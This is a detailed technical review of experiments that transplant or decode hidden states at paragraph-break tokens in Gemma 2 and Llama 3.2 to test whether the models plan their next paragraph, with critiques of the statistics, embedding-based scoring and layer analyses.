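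Without a transplant, Gemma has no topic to write about, so its text has essentially nothing in common with the original. The transplant lowers the distance to 0.214, and only the moved states can account for the drop. When Pochinkov and colleagues plotted the texts in two dimensions, with similar texts close together, the transplant texts for each topic pair formed a cluster that lined up with the originals, while the texts from the bare neutral prompt were scattered.

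However, revealing two tokens lowers the distance by 0.670, which is 88% of the 0.759 reduction from the transplant. The paper's abstract presents the result as insight into the model's "capacity to plan ahead", but its conclusion more cautiously places most, though not all, of the information in the first two tokens of the new paragraph.

Even with the full original context, Gemma would write a somewhat different paragraph on a second attempt, so a distance of zero is not a realistic target. The 2024 experiment did not include such a rewrite for comparison. *ParaScopes* did, and with the same embedding model it reached a similarity of 0.82, or a distance of 0.18, though for a different language model and different texts. If that figure held here too, the transplant would remove about 96% of the removable distance and two revealed tokens about 84%. Both would be close to the best possible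 score, leaving little room to distinguish them.

The transplant's cosine distances also vary widely, and their standard deviation is about as large as their mean. Since cosine distance cannot be negative, the distribution must have a long upper tail, with many texts very close to the original and a minority far from it.

### The first token comes free

This transplant covers all layers, so it also copies the source run's probabilities for the first token. If the source run was about to write "Renewable", the transplant run will probably write it too, and Gemma can then continue from that visible word. Pochinkov and colleagues added the revealed tokens to correct for this.

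The one-token baseline is the direct control. It has a slight advantage over the transplant because it supplies the actual first token, while the moved state supplies only the probabilities, and sampling from them may produce a different token. The baseline's distance is still 0.616, compared with 0.214 for the transplant, so the double newline passes on considerably more than the first token.

The two-token baseline is a stricter test than the leak requires, and it scores well largely because of how these paragraphs begin. In a later post about the project, Pochinkov and colleagues wrote that the first token typically named the topic, and for further tests they told the model not to mention the topic explicitly. A model that sees the opening words "Renewable energy" hardly needs a transplant to recover the subject, whereas the first two words of a paragraph that opens with "There are many"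 would reveal almost nothing about it.

The comparison therefore shows only that, in texts of this kind, the transplant is slightly more informative than two words. Testing whether the state carries a general topic or just a couple of words requires paragraphs whose opening words do not name the subject.

The scoring may make opening words even more important. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted filler text at different places in documents and measured how far the embedding moved. Filler at the beginning lowered the similarity by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end. They did not test all-mpnet-base-v2, but the bias appeared in every type of embedding model they compared. With such a bias, a text that starts on the right subject and then drifts still scores well. This would help the transplant, which tends to get the first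 word right. It would help the two-token baseline at least as much if the scored text included the revealed words.

### How solid is the lead over two words?

The remaining difference of 0.089 between the transplant and two revealed tokens cannot come from the first two words. Pochinkov and colleagues applied a t-test to this difference, dividing it by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. They report t = −8.79, which is negative because the transplant's distance is smaller, and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

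The published means and standard deviations give almost the same number:

$$t \approx \frac{0.214 - 0.303}{\sqrt{(0.210^2 + 0.239^2)/1000}} \approx -8.8$$

This calculation treats the 1,000 texts as independent, but they come in groups of 50 that share a prompt. If a transplant works well for one text about renewable energy, it will probably work well for the other 49, so they add less evidence than 49 texts on new topics would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct the standard error for groups like these, and gives a real example in which the corrected value was three times the uncorrected one. For equal groups of $m$ texts, the correction comes to

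$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where SE is the standard error and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the results are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and nothing changes. If all results in a group are identical, $\rho$ is one, and each group counts as a single observation.

With $m = 50$, even a weak correlation has a large effect. At $\rho = 0.1$ the size of t would fall from 8.8 to about 3.6, which is still convincing. At $\rho = 0.5$ it would fall to about 1.7, below the roughly 2.1 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with 20 groups. Pochinkov and colleagues give no results by topic pair, so we can't tell which case applies. A better test would average the 50 texts for each pair under both conditions and compare the 20 pairs of averages. This would also account for both conditions using the same topics.

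These concerns don't undermine the main effect. Even if each topic pair counted as one observation, the difference between the transplant and the bare neutral prompt would have a t of about 15. Only the transplant's small advantage over two revealed tokens might disappear with 20 new topic pairs.

### Longer topics, partly lost

If the double newline carried only the next word or two, the transplant should fail when a topic takes more words to state. Pochinkov and colleagues tried more complex topics and concluded, in an appendix, that the double newline captures only part of such a topic. They call the evidence anecdotal because they looked at dozens of examples but did not run the full experiment. They print three cases, each with three texts generated after a transplant.

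| Topic | Original opening | Openings after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative energy storage | "Alternative energy storage is now a crucial topic" | "Alternative energy sources are becoming increasingly", followed by "important" (twice) or "popular" (once) |
| Astrophysics recent findings | "Astrophysics has recently made strides in understanding" | "Recent advancements in artificial intelligence" (twice); "Recent research has shown that the use of AI in healthcare" (once) |
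| Renewable energy sources | "Renewable energy sources are sources of energy that" | "It is important to note that", leading to renewable energy (twice) or AI in healthcare (once) |

In the first case, all three texts keep "Alternative energy" but lose "storage". They then mention solar panels and wind turbines, as one would expect from any model that had just written those two words. A state that carried either the two words or a vague idea of green energy would give this result.

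The astrophysics case is a clearer failure. All three texts begin with "Recent", so the state transferred something of "recent findings", but not astrophysics. A state that reliably carried the topic should have led Gemma back to it after a neutral opening such as "Recent advancements in", but Gemma wrote about artificial intelligence. AI in healthcare also appears in the third case, where nobody had asked for it, so it may be a default subject for Gemma when the context doesn't provide one.

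The renewable-energy case, by contrast, is direct evidence that the transplant can carry a subject independently of the opening words. Every text opens with a disclaimer. In two of them, Gemma writes more than 20 words about general knowledge and professional advice, none of which indicate a subject, and then begins a new sentence with "Renewable energy sources". The first token, "It", cannot have supplied that phrase, so the topic must have stayed available in the keys and values at the double newline until Gemma used it. However, this evidence comes from only two texts, and Pochinkov and colleagues call the case very unusual.

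The openings are also somewhat puzzling, because six of the nine texts start with a different word from the original even though the transplant was expected to leak the first token. Perhaps the source run also gave "Recent" and "It" a high probability, and the original text happened to start with another likely word. Or perhaps the transplant did not reproduce the final-layer state exactly. The appendix does not show which explanation is right. If the second is, the leak would be smaller than Pochinkov and colleagues assumed, and the comparison with revealed tokens would be stricter on the transplant than necessary.

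### Topics that the prompt had already stated

The user's request named both topics before Gemma generated any text. At the double newline, attention can therefore copy the topic from "Tell me about topic 2" into the hidden state. A good score shows that the state carries the subject of the next paragraph, but not that Gemma had computed anything about that paragraph beyond what the user had asked for.

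The 2024 experiment lacks a useful baseline, which is how well a reader could predict the upcoming text from the preceding text alone, without hidden states. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) included this comparison for stories in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* and found that hidden states clearly beat text-only predictors only for the very next event. For Gemma's two-topic texts, prediction from the text would be trivial, since the answer is in the prompt.

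The small number of topics also limits how much information a good score requires. Twenty pairs have at most 20 different second topics, so identifying one takes at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. The 50 texts for each pair are probably very similar, because they answer the same request at a low temperature. A state that carried only the label "renewable energy" could therefore lead the model to generate text close to all 50.

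One could use the existing texts to test whether a state carries more than the subject, by measuring whether each transplant text is closer to its own original than to the other 49 originals from the same prompt. If it is not, the state carried the subject but nothing specific to that paragraph. Even a perfect method would find limited detail, because much of the variation among the 50 paragraphs comes from random sampling after the double newline, and no state at that position can contain the results of that sampling.

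Because the two paragraphs are about different things, text about the second topic can't be left over from the first paragraph. In an ordinary essay, where each paragraph continues the one before, a transplant might reproduce the subject merely because the state contains a summary of the earlier text. Pochinkov and colleagues chose abrupt topic changes partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that such texts may not represent realistic writing. A sudden switch requested by the user may also be the situation in which a boundary token is most likely to hold the next subject, because nothing in the previous paragraph leads up to it.

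*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment with suitable caution, as a finding that tokens where the context shifts "may encode information about the next paragraph". Pochinkov and colleagues expect the finding to hold for other transformers. The general effect did reappear in their larger study of Llama 3.2 3B, which used more varied texts and the same embedding model, but the transplant's average distance was 0.67, about three times the 0.214 measured in Gemma.

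## Llama 3.2: comparing transplants with revealed words and a trained decoder

The Gemma texts covered only 20 topic pairs. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the transplant on far more varied texts, using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a model with three billion parameters and 28 layers. They also used a trained map to turn the same token's internal vectors into a paragraph without a receiving prompt.

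### Texts that the model wrote itself

A state can only carry information about a continuation the model was likely to write, so the source texts had to come from Llama. Pochinkov and colleagues took a million excerpts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and had a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, turn each one into a writing request. Each request named a document type, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama answered the requests at a temperature of 0.3. Splitting its answers at every double newline gave about ten million paragraphs, including section headings.

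The transplant, which they call Continuation ParaScope, worked as it had in Gemma, and Llama then wrote up to 128 tokens.

For comparison, Llama also wrote from the neutral prompt alone and from the neutral prompt plus the first one, five or ten tokens of the original paragraph. The researchers left out texts where the revealed tokens made up more than half of the paragraph, so the ten-token baseline covers only paragraphs of at least 20 tokens. In another condition, called regeneration, Llama received the original request and everything it had written so far, then wrote the next paragraph again.

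### From a hidden state to a paragraph through SONAR

The other reader uses a text autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a text into a single vector and a decoder turns that vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues used SONAR, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built from a translation model. Its encoder averages its token vectors into one, and its decoder can attend only to that vector. In their example, a 36-word sentence about a diabetes researcher comes back with every name intact and a few words replaced by synonyms, such as "warned" for "cautioned".

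The synonyms are a consequence of the training, which minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAE}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}}$ penalizes bad translations, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAE}}$ penalizes errors in restoring a sentence from a corrupted copy. Duquenne and colleagues also trained a version that gave plain copying the same weight as translation. It reproduced its input almost perfectly (94.6 on a 100-point scale of word overlap, against 41.7 for the final SONAR), but its translations into English were much worse. SONAR vectors therefore store a text's meaning better than its wording.

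Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from Llama's activations at the double newline to the SONAR vector of the paragraph that followed:

$$\hat{s} = Wz + b, \qquad z = \mathrm{normalize}\big([a_t^{17}, m_t^{17}, \dots, a_t^{28}, m_t^{28}]\big)$$

Here $a_t^l$ and $m_t^l$ are what the attention and the feed-forward network of layer $l$ add to the residual stream. Normalizing gives each number a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The map uses only the last 12 layers. Its output $\hat{s}$ has 1,024 numbers, which SONAR's decoder turns into a paragraph. The paper calls this method TAE ParaScope, after "text autoencoder".

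The linear map takes 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers each as input and has about 75 million weights, trained on 100,000 paragraphs. A larger, nonlinear network did no better (an average similarity of 0.50, against 0.51 for the linear map on the same scale), so linearity was probably not what limited the method's performance.

The SONAR decoder can add details that the state did not contain, as Llama's own layers can after a transplant. Duquenne and colleagues warn that a decoder may restore information through its own language modeling instead of taking it from the vector. So a fluent, specific sentence is evidence about the state only where it agrees with the original paragraph.

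### How close the texts came

Pochinkov and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to measure how similar each text's embedding was to that of the original paragraph, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the texts against a rubric. In the table, "related subject" means at least neighboring domains, such as history and archaeology. "Basic detail" means some shared details without specifics, and "moderate detail" means shared details with some supporting facts. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

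| Method | Similarity | Related subject | Basic detail | Moderate detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt only | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Transplant | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Ten revealed tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| Trained map | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Regeneration from full context | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |
| Original passed through SONAR | 0.94 | – | – | – |

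Regeneration stays below 1 because Llama samples its words and so writes a different version of the paragraph on each attempt. As with Gemma, no state at the double newline can contain the outcome of that sampling. This makes 0.82 the natural target for a transplant, and the gap between the neutral prompt and regeneration a better scale than zero to one. The transplant closes

$$\frac{0.43 - 0.20}{0.82 - 0.20} \approx 37\%$$

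of that gap, five revealed tokens close 48%, and the trained map closes 56%.

The researchers got the 0.94 by encoding the original paragraph with SONAR and decoding it again, so it shows only how much the autoencoder loses. The trained map has to work without the finished paragraph, so it could not be expected to reach 0.94.

BLEURT, a trained metric that rates a text against a reference, ranks the methods in the same order. The transplant scores 0.36, five revealed tokens and the trained map each score 0.40, and regeneration scores 0.62. The neutral prompt alone scores 0.19.

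An earlier forum post about the project reports lower similarities: 0.33 for the transplant, 0.44 for five revealed tokens and 0.51 for the trained map. They are lower mainly because the post used the older embedding model from the Gemma experiment, all-mpnet-base-v2. The paper keeps those numbers in an appendix. The post also reports a subject match of 83% for the map and 53% for the transplant, counting even vaguely similar fields, such as biology and physics, as matches. At the paper's stricter threshold, the map scores 78% in the post and 76% in the paper. The transplant's judged scores are the same in both after rounding, so the difference probably comes from a retrained map, though the paper doesn't explain it.

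### Why one reader keeps the subject and the other the details

The trained map stays near the subject more often than the transplant (76% against 43%), but the transplant reproduces moderate detail more often (15% against 3%). This is partly because the two methods produce text differently.

A linear regression approximates the average of all the vectors that could follow a given state. If the state shows that a paragraph on migraines is coming but leaves open whether it will discuss triggers or treatments, the regression predicts a vector in between. This average keeps the subject, which the possible paragraphs share, but blurs the details that differ. A transplant instead makes Llama write one particular paragraph. The details can match too if it happens to be the right paragraph, but otherwise everything may be wrong. When Pochinkov and colleagues read the outputs, they found that transplants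 tended to be either quite accurate or completely wrong.

Averaging also raises the similarity score. Suppose that a state leaves two equally likely paragraphs open and that their vectors are at right angles. A reader that picks one of them at random is right half the time and scores 0.5 on average. A reader whose vector lies halfway between them scores cos 45°, or 0.71, every time, without having any more information. In general, let $\mu$ be the average of the unit vectors of all the paragraphs that the state leaves open. Then the expected scores are

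$$\text{random pick: } \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \text{average direction: } \lVert\mu\rVert$$

If a random pick scores 0.43 overall, a reader that averages could therefore score as much as $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$. The trained map's 0.55 is within that range. This calculation is only a rough guide, because SONAR's decoder turns the average back into text before scoring, but it makes the map's higher similarity poor evidence that the map extracts more from the state.

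The difference in subject match is harder to dismiss. If the hidden state determines the subject, every paragraph consistent with that state is on that subject, so a randomly chosen one should be too. But the paragraphs generated from transplants missed the subject more than half the time, even though the threshold was lenient enough that a judge could reasonably count migraines and sleep as related domains.

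The map's 3% on moderate detail probably understates how much information the state holds, because much of the map's text is repetitive. The forum post reports that only 2% of the map's texts were at least mostly coherent, compared with 53% for the transplant and 81% for regeneration. An informal test in the comments of *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a blog post connected with the project, suggests a cause. Adding random noise to SONAR vectors made the decoded text start to break down when the cosine similarity to the true vector fell below about 0.9. A predicted vector below that similarity can still capture the right subject but decode into repetitive text.

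Pochinkov and colleagues also checked whether the methods succeed on the same paragraphs, using Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two methods rank them. The linear and nonlinear maps agreed closely (τ = 0.82), but the linear map and the transplant agreed much less (τ = 0.43). Ignoring ties, the linear map and the transplant ranked about 72% of paragraph pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. If methods usually failed because the state lacked the paragraph's subject, these two should fail on the same paragraphs more often.

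### Form that survives without content

The paper prints five randomly selected paragraphs with both reconstructions of each. Five examples are too few to estimate how often anything happens, but they show the kind of text behind the scores.

| Original paragraph | After the transplant | Through the trained map |
|---|---|---|
| Closing advice on managing migraine triggers | Closing advice on sleeping well | Managing and preventing migraine symptoms |
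| Report on the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto | "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]" | Report on a 2019 "CDF International Conference on Poetry" in Cologne |
| Startups and investors preparing for new rules | Recent developments in quantum computing | New rules on investing and their effect on transparency |
| "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy" | "In conclusion, the concept of 'nothingness'" | "In the final analysis, the legacy of pluralism" |
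| A company president on a new storage facility, as a quotation | The heading "Expected outcomes:" | A quotation about the opening of "new premises", given twice |

In three of the five cases, the transplant keeps the type of paragraph but loses its subject. The migraine paragraph opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers", explains how the reader will benefit and ends on an encouraging note. After the transplant, Llama writes "Understanding the importance of sleep" and follows the same pattern, ending with a call to take the first step towards better sleep. The trained map's output is still about migraines, but it uses the word "symptoms" five times in three sentences.

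The conference case is more extreme. Llama writes a complete report, with speakers, topics and attendance, but leaves a bracketed blank wherever a fact should go, including "[Field]" where the original had poetry. The blanks are typical of this model and not damage from the transplant, since the original paragraph about the storage facility also attributes its quotation to "[Name]". Llama seems to leave them when a text needs a fact that the context doesn't supply. After the transplant, it had enough information to begin a conference report, but its context no longer included the request with the name, year and field.

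The first word could account for some of the evidence that the state carries a template for the paragraph. The transplant copies the probabilities for the first token, and a paragraph that starts with "Understanding" in an otherwise empty context may well turn into self-help advice. Similarly, "In" often leads to "In conclusion" in Llama's essays. The first word doesn't explain the conference example, because "The" could begin a paragraph about anything. Comparing the transplants with texts written after a single revealed token would separate the effect of the first word from that of a template. The rubric has a dimension for structure, but Pochinkov and colleagues concentrate on coherence, subject, entities and detail.

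The state did contain information about poetry. From activations at the same double newline, the trained map produced text about a poetry conference, and its invented "CDF" is one letter away from "CDI". It also recovered migraines where the transplant produced sleep. So the subject was readable from the token, but that information was not enough to make Llama write about the subject in the neutral prompt, possibly because this copy is rarely necessary. In ordinary writing, later tokens can get the subject from the request and the previous paragraphs.

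The map's 76% is open to doubt because each document here stays on one subject, so a paragraph about migraines usually follows other paragraphs about migraines. The Gemma texts, by contrast, changed topic at the double newline. Here, a state that merely summarized the text so far would let the map name the next paragraph's subject correctly. The map may even have learned to infer the next subject from the earlier text itself, a risk that Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge for probes in general. One could test whether a decoded text is closer to the paragraph after the double newline than to the one before it. One could also compare the map with another of the same kind that receives the previous paragraph's SONAR vector instead of Llama's activations. Without such controls, a paragraph's form is in one respect better evidence about the future than its subject, because the fact that a conclusion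 comes next is not simply carried over from the preceding paragraph.

### What five revealed tokens are worth

The paper's abstract describes the decoded information as equivalent to "5+ tokens of future context", and its discussion speaks of a limited "lookahead" of five to ten tokens. These numbers come from matching scores. If $S(K)$ is the average score with $K$ revealed tokens, a reader's equivalent $K^*$ is the value at which

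$$S(K^*) = S_{\text{reader}}$$

This definition does not require the reader to recover the next $K^*$ tokens. In the migraine case, for example, Llama's text after the transplant shares one opening word with the original. The information may also extend past the fifth token, because the subject of a paragraph is relevant to all of it.

The result also depends on the score. On similarity, the trained map scores slightly above five revealed tokens and the transplant scores below them. On moderate detail, the transplant comes close to five tokens and the map falls far short. On subject, the map scores 76%, higher than even ten revealed tokens at 51%. "5+" is therefore a fair summary of the map's similarity score, but no single number describes how much either method recovers.

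The 51% for ten revealed tokens is suspicious because, according to the forum post, five revealed tokens kept a related subject 55% of the time. It is hard to believe that revealing five more would make Llama lose the subject slightly more often, if both figures refer to the same texts. The exclusion of short paragraphs may explain the drop, since it removes more texts at ten tokens than at five. Whatever the cause, the map's lead over ten revealed tokens shouldn't carry much weight.

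Five tokens reveal much more about some paragraphs than others. "Understanding your migraine triggers" identifies the subject in four words, while "In conclusion, the concept of" takes about six tokens and reveals nothing about it. The baseline averages over both kinds, so a state that always carried only the subject could match that average while doing worse than the revealed words on the first paragraph and better on the second. As before, the transplant also gets its first word almost automatically.

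Embedding models' bias toward opening words further complicates the comparison, as it did for Gemma, and later work suggests that this scorer shares it. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, could find a document from a passage at a known position in it. Most did better when the passage came early. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, say the Qwen3-Embedding family favors openings.

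Zeng and colleagues report that the effect grows with document length, so it should be milder for texts of at most 128 tokens than for long documents. But it also appears in short passages. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared the embeddings of whole passages, which averaged 146 words, with the embeddings of their parts. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. Writers tend to state their topic early, which would explain part of the difference. It would not explain all of it, because when Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences of their documents, whichever sentence came first still tended to get more weight.

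An embedding model's position bias depends on its training data. Yu and colleagues trained eight models on data in which the relevant passage always came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of a document, and each model came to favor the position used in its training. Training on an even mixture of positions reduced the sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. Scoring the paragraphs with a model trained on such a mixture would show how much of the five-token figure depends on opening words. A simpler check would be to delete the first ten or twenty tokens from every text before scoring it.

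The scale also has an upper limit. When Pochinkov and colleagues revealed more of the original, similarity rose quickly up to ten tokens and leveled off at about 20. Revealing 100 made no substantial difference. With 20 tokens revealed, Llama's continuation is already about as close to the original as a regenerated paragraph would be. A state that carried a detailed plan for the entire paragraph would therefore score roughly 20 tokens, and so would a state that carried only its first sentence. A score of five tokens rules out a complete plan that the readers could fully use, but it gives little indication of how far ahead the information reaches.

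The researchers also point out that a short paragraph, which Llama would have ended after one sentence in its original context, may run on in the neutral prompt, where nothing indicates that the text is a heading or a one-line transition. The extra sentences lower the similarity even if the first one is perfect. This affects both the transplant and the revealed-token baseline, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

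### Decoding the outline of a whole document

Pochinkov and colleagues then used the same kind of linear map to predict the plan of an entire answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarized each of the small model's answers as an outline of four or five points, and SONAR encoded the outline as a single vector. They trained the map to predict this vector from the small model's activations at the newline after the request, before the model had begun its answer. For comparison, Gemma 3 27B wrote its own outlines from the request and the finished text.

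The decoded outlines had at least a moderate subject match in 54% of cases. Only 24% shared even one basic detail with the original outline, compared with 57% for the paragraph map, although the rubrics differ slightly. The printed examples are also much rougher than the paragraphs:

- An outline on the birds of the Pacific Flyway, a migration route, became one on "Pacific Waterfowl", with points about habitats and conservation.
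- An outline on *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species of small stature, turned into one on "small-scale dinosaurs".
- An outline on student loans became a list about school spending that repeats "Increased Expenditure" more than ten times.

The subject match is weak evidence of planning, because the request already contained a title and a list of topics. A state that summarized the request would be enough to produce the match. If anything, 54% is low for information that appeared just before the newline.

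That low figure suggests that some of the failure lies in the decoding. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that Llama either doesn't plan at the scale of an outline or doesn't encode the plan in a form that a linear map can extract. SONAR may also contribute to the failure. Duquenne and colleagues designed it for sentences, and a numbered outline with subpoints is a very different kind of text to encode in 1,024 numbers. SONAR works for paragraphs, since encoding and decoding the original gives 0.94. The outline experiment compares the decoded outlines only with Gemma's, so it doesn't show how well SONAR can reproduce an outline from the correct vector.

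## Gemma 2: which layers and which tokens carry the next paragraph

A double newline can pass on much of the next paragraph's subject, but the scores so far don't show which layers hold that information or whether earlier tokens already carried it. Pochinkov and colleagues ran three smaller tests on these questions in *ParaScopes*. They mixed the layers of two source runs, transplanted the tokens around a paragraph break one at a time, and put double newlines in places where the text had none.

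The researchers returned to Gemma 2 9B for these tests because Llama 3 merges a full stop and the double newline after it into a single token, and they wanted to examine the two separately. The source texts again had two paragraphs on unrelated topics, but this time they told Gemma not to name the topics. The prompt they print for the layer test lacks this instruction, so the first word may have revealed the topic in that test.

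### Mixing the layers of two source runs

Both source runs in the layer test begin with 50 words on cleaning a house. In run A the second paragraph is about polycystic kidney disease, and in run B it is about monster trucks. The researchers saved the double newline's states from both runs and joined them at a cut-off layer $K$:

$$\tilde{h}^l = \begin{cases} h_A^l & \text{if } l \le K \\ h_B^l & \text{if } l > K \end{cases}$$

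They placed this hybrid in the neutral prompt, let Gemma write, and measured how similar the result was to each of the two original paragraphs. They did this for every $K$, and also with the two runs swapped.

Such a hybrid could not arise in ordinary computation, because the truck states in the upper layers do not follow from the kidney states below them. It is still informative because of how later tokens use an earlier one. As Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, set out, each layer computes a token's keys and values from that token's state after the layer below. Leaving out normalization,

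$$k^{l+1} = W_K^{l+1} h^l, \qquad v^{l+1} = W_V^{l+1} h^l$$

When Gemma writes its new paragraph, attention in layers 1 to $K+1$ uses the double newline's keys and values from the kidney run, and attention in the higher layers uses those from the truck run. Raising $K$ by one changes the keys and values in just one layer. If the text then moves toward kidney disease, later tokens must be getting the subject through attention in that layer.

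The lower layers, up to layer 25 of 42, changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, at 0.15 to 0.25, and the output layer added about 0.1. The figures for the middle layers presumably describe several layers together, because ten layers that each added 0.15 would move the similarity by 1.5, more than the whole distance from an unrelated text to an identical one.

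The jump at the output layer comes from the first word, the only word the final-layer state can affect, so Pochinkov and colleagues do not count it as planning. The jump is about half as large as the effect of the middle layers, which shows how much the first word alone can add to these scores.

The weak effect of the lower layers is partly expected. Both runs have the same token at this position, so their states start from the same embedding and can differ only by what attention has brought in from the rest of the text. The subject may not have reached the double newline by layer 25, or it may have been there without attention carrying it to later tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used a method that could distinguish these explanations. In what they call freezing, they copied the states of all earlier tokens at one layer unchanged to every layer above. In three models with 32 layers, freezing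 the states at about layer 15 or later hardly affected answers about capital cities. If Gemma still wrote about monster trucks after a transplant that repeated the layer-25 state in all higher layers, the subject must already have been in that state.

In another experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave the models the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" from a second prompt. Swapping the state in the lower two thirds of the network changed the answer to Paris. In the top third, the models still answered Rome, apparently because they had already read the country from that token. Gemma's sensitive band reaches well into the top third. One reason may be that "Italy" identifies the country from the first layer on, while a double newline has to collect its subject from elsewhere before other tokens can read it. The length of the output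 may also matter, since a model needs the country only briefly to answer a question about a capital, but depends on the transplanted token throughout a paragraph written from a neutral prompt.

The band also overlaps with the layers (about 30 and up) where attention outputs differed least between the two paragraphs in the 2024 experiment. Pochinkov and colleagues suspected that by those layers the model was producing text similar in form for both topics. If the layer test is right, the outputs still differ in subject despite being similar overall.

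### One topic pair and the best of many texts

The layer test compares only one pair of topics, kidney disease and monster trucks. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the layers 60 to 80% of the way up are the most relevant to planning, somewhat higher than the halfway point that worked best in GPT-J. We can't tell from one pair how much the edges of that range would shift for other subjects. Closely related topics, such as two kidney diseases, might well depend on different layers than these two do.

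The scoring also makes the size of the effects hard to interpret. Single outputs were noisy, so the researchers generated many texts for each hybrid and used the one that best matched each reference paragraph. (They give the number as 100 in one place and 64 in another.) This is a reasonable way to find out whether the information is available at all, but it largely hides how often Gemma uses it. If a fraction $p$ of the texts is about trucks, the chance that at least one of 64 is about trucks is

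$$1 - (1-p)^{64}$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is already 99.9%. So if changing some layers raised the share of truck texts from 10% to 90%, the best match would change little. The change of less than 0.05 from the first 25 layers could therefore hide a considerable shift in what Gemma usually writes, and layers 25 to 35 may have a larger effect than 0.25 suggests. The share of texts on each subject would be a more useful measure, and could be computed from the same samples.

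### Moving the tokens on either side of the break

Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted each token within ten places of the double newline, one at a time, into the neutral prompt to find out when the next subject appears. They generated 64 texts per position and compared them with both original paragraphs. In their main example, a paragraph on blockchain comes before one on ancient Mayan architecture. The last row below gives the mean over 20 topic pairs, with the reported spread.

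| Similarity to | Tokens before the break | Double newline | Tokens after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain paragraph | 0.45–0.55 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Mayan architecture paragraph | 0.05–0.15 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Second paragraph, 20 pairs | 0.12 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |

The rise at the double newline is too large to be chance. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 20 pairs, the difference of 0.36 is more than nine times its standard error:

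$$\frac{0.48 - 0.12}{\sqrt{(0.08^2 + 0.15^2)/20}} \approx 9.5$$

This calculation counts each topic pair once, so it avoids the problem of grouped texts that affected the 2024 comparison.

The evidence about upcoming text is in the first two columns. The further rise after the break is much less interesting, because a token five places into the second paragraph follows several words that Gemma has already written there, and its state can simply reflect those words.

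Pochinkov and colleagues read those columns as moderate evidence that Gemma is "relatively myopic" and focuses mostly on the paragraph it is writing. The request named both topics before Gemma wrote a word, so any token in the blockchain paragraph could have carried "Mayan architecture" forward. The topic's absence from the transplanted texts therefore can't be because it was still undecided. This absence also fits the 2024 attention patterns, in which tokens near the break attended almost exclusively to their own paragraph.

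But the test is poorly suited to finding a later topic in an earlier state. An all-layer transplant copies the prediction for the next token. In the middle of a sentence about blockchain, that token is the next word about blockchain, and Gemma continues from it. Even if the state also carried the Mayan topic for later use, the text would open on blockchain and score low. The method is not very sensitive to the current topic either, since texts from tokens inside the blockchain paragraph reach only about 0.5 on blockchain. Those texts are also at a disadvantage because they continue from the end of the paragraph but are scored against the whole paragraph, whereas the texts for the second topic start at or near the beginning of theirs.

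This problem mostly doesn't affect the full stop at the end of the first paragraph. A double newline follows it, so after a transplant Gemma should write a double newline and start a new paragraph, with the full stop's keys and values as its only link to the source. If the 0.05–0.15 in the blockchain example includes the full stop, that token carried almost nothing about Mayan architecture that Gemma could use. This would be the test's best evidence that the subject first appears at the double newline, but the published average for the 20 pairs does not separate the full stop from the tokens before it. A similar check for those earlier tokens would be to add a double newline after the transplanted token and score the paragraph that follows.

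A blank result at the full stop would also be informative because models can store context in punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 still performed well when the states of nearly all tokens were set to zero in layers 7 to 11, as long as full stops and question marks kept theirs. In a Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient in only three layers, and it wasn't necessary in any of those three. So Gemma does not seem to summarize everything it has read at each punctuation mark, and the topic at the double newline is probably not just part of a general summary.

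The claim that the next subject appears only at the boundary is limited in two ways. The test covered only ten tokens, little more than the last few words of the first paragraph, so it left out earlier states, including those of the request. Pochinkov and colleagues also point out that planning information may be spread over many tokens. If so, transplanting one token at a time could miss it at every position.

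### Putting a paragraph break where none belongs

The position test does not show whether the double newline itself introduces the next subject or just happens to be where the subject changes. To test this, the researchers replaced tokens near the break with a double newline, ran Gemma on the altered text and transplanted the state at the inserted token. They scored the results against the original second paragraph.

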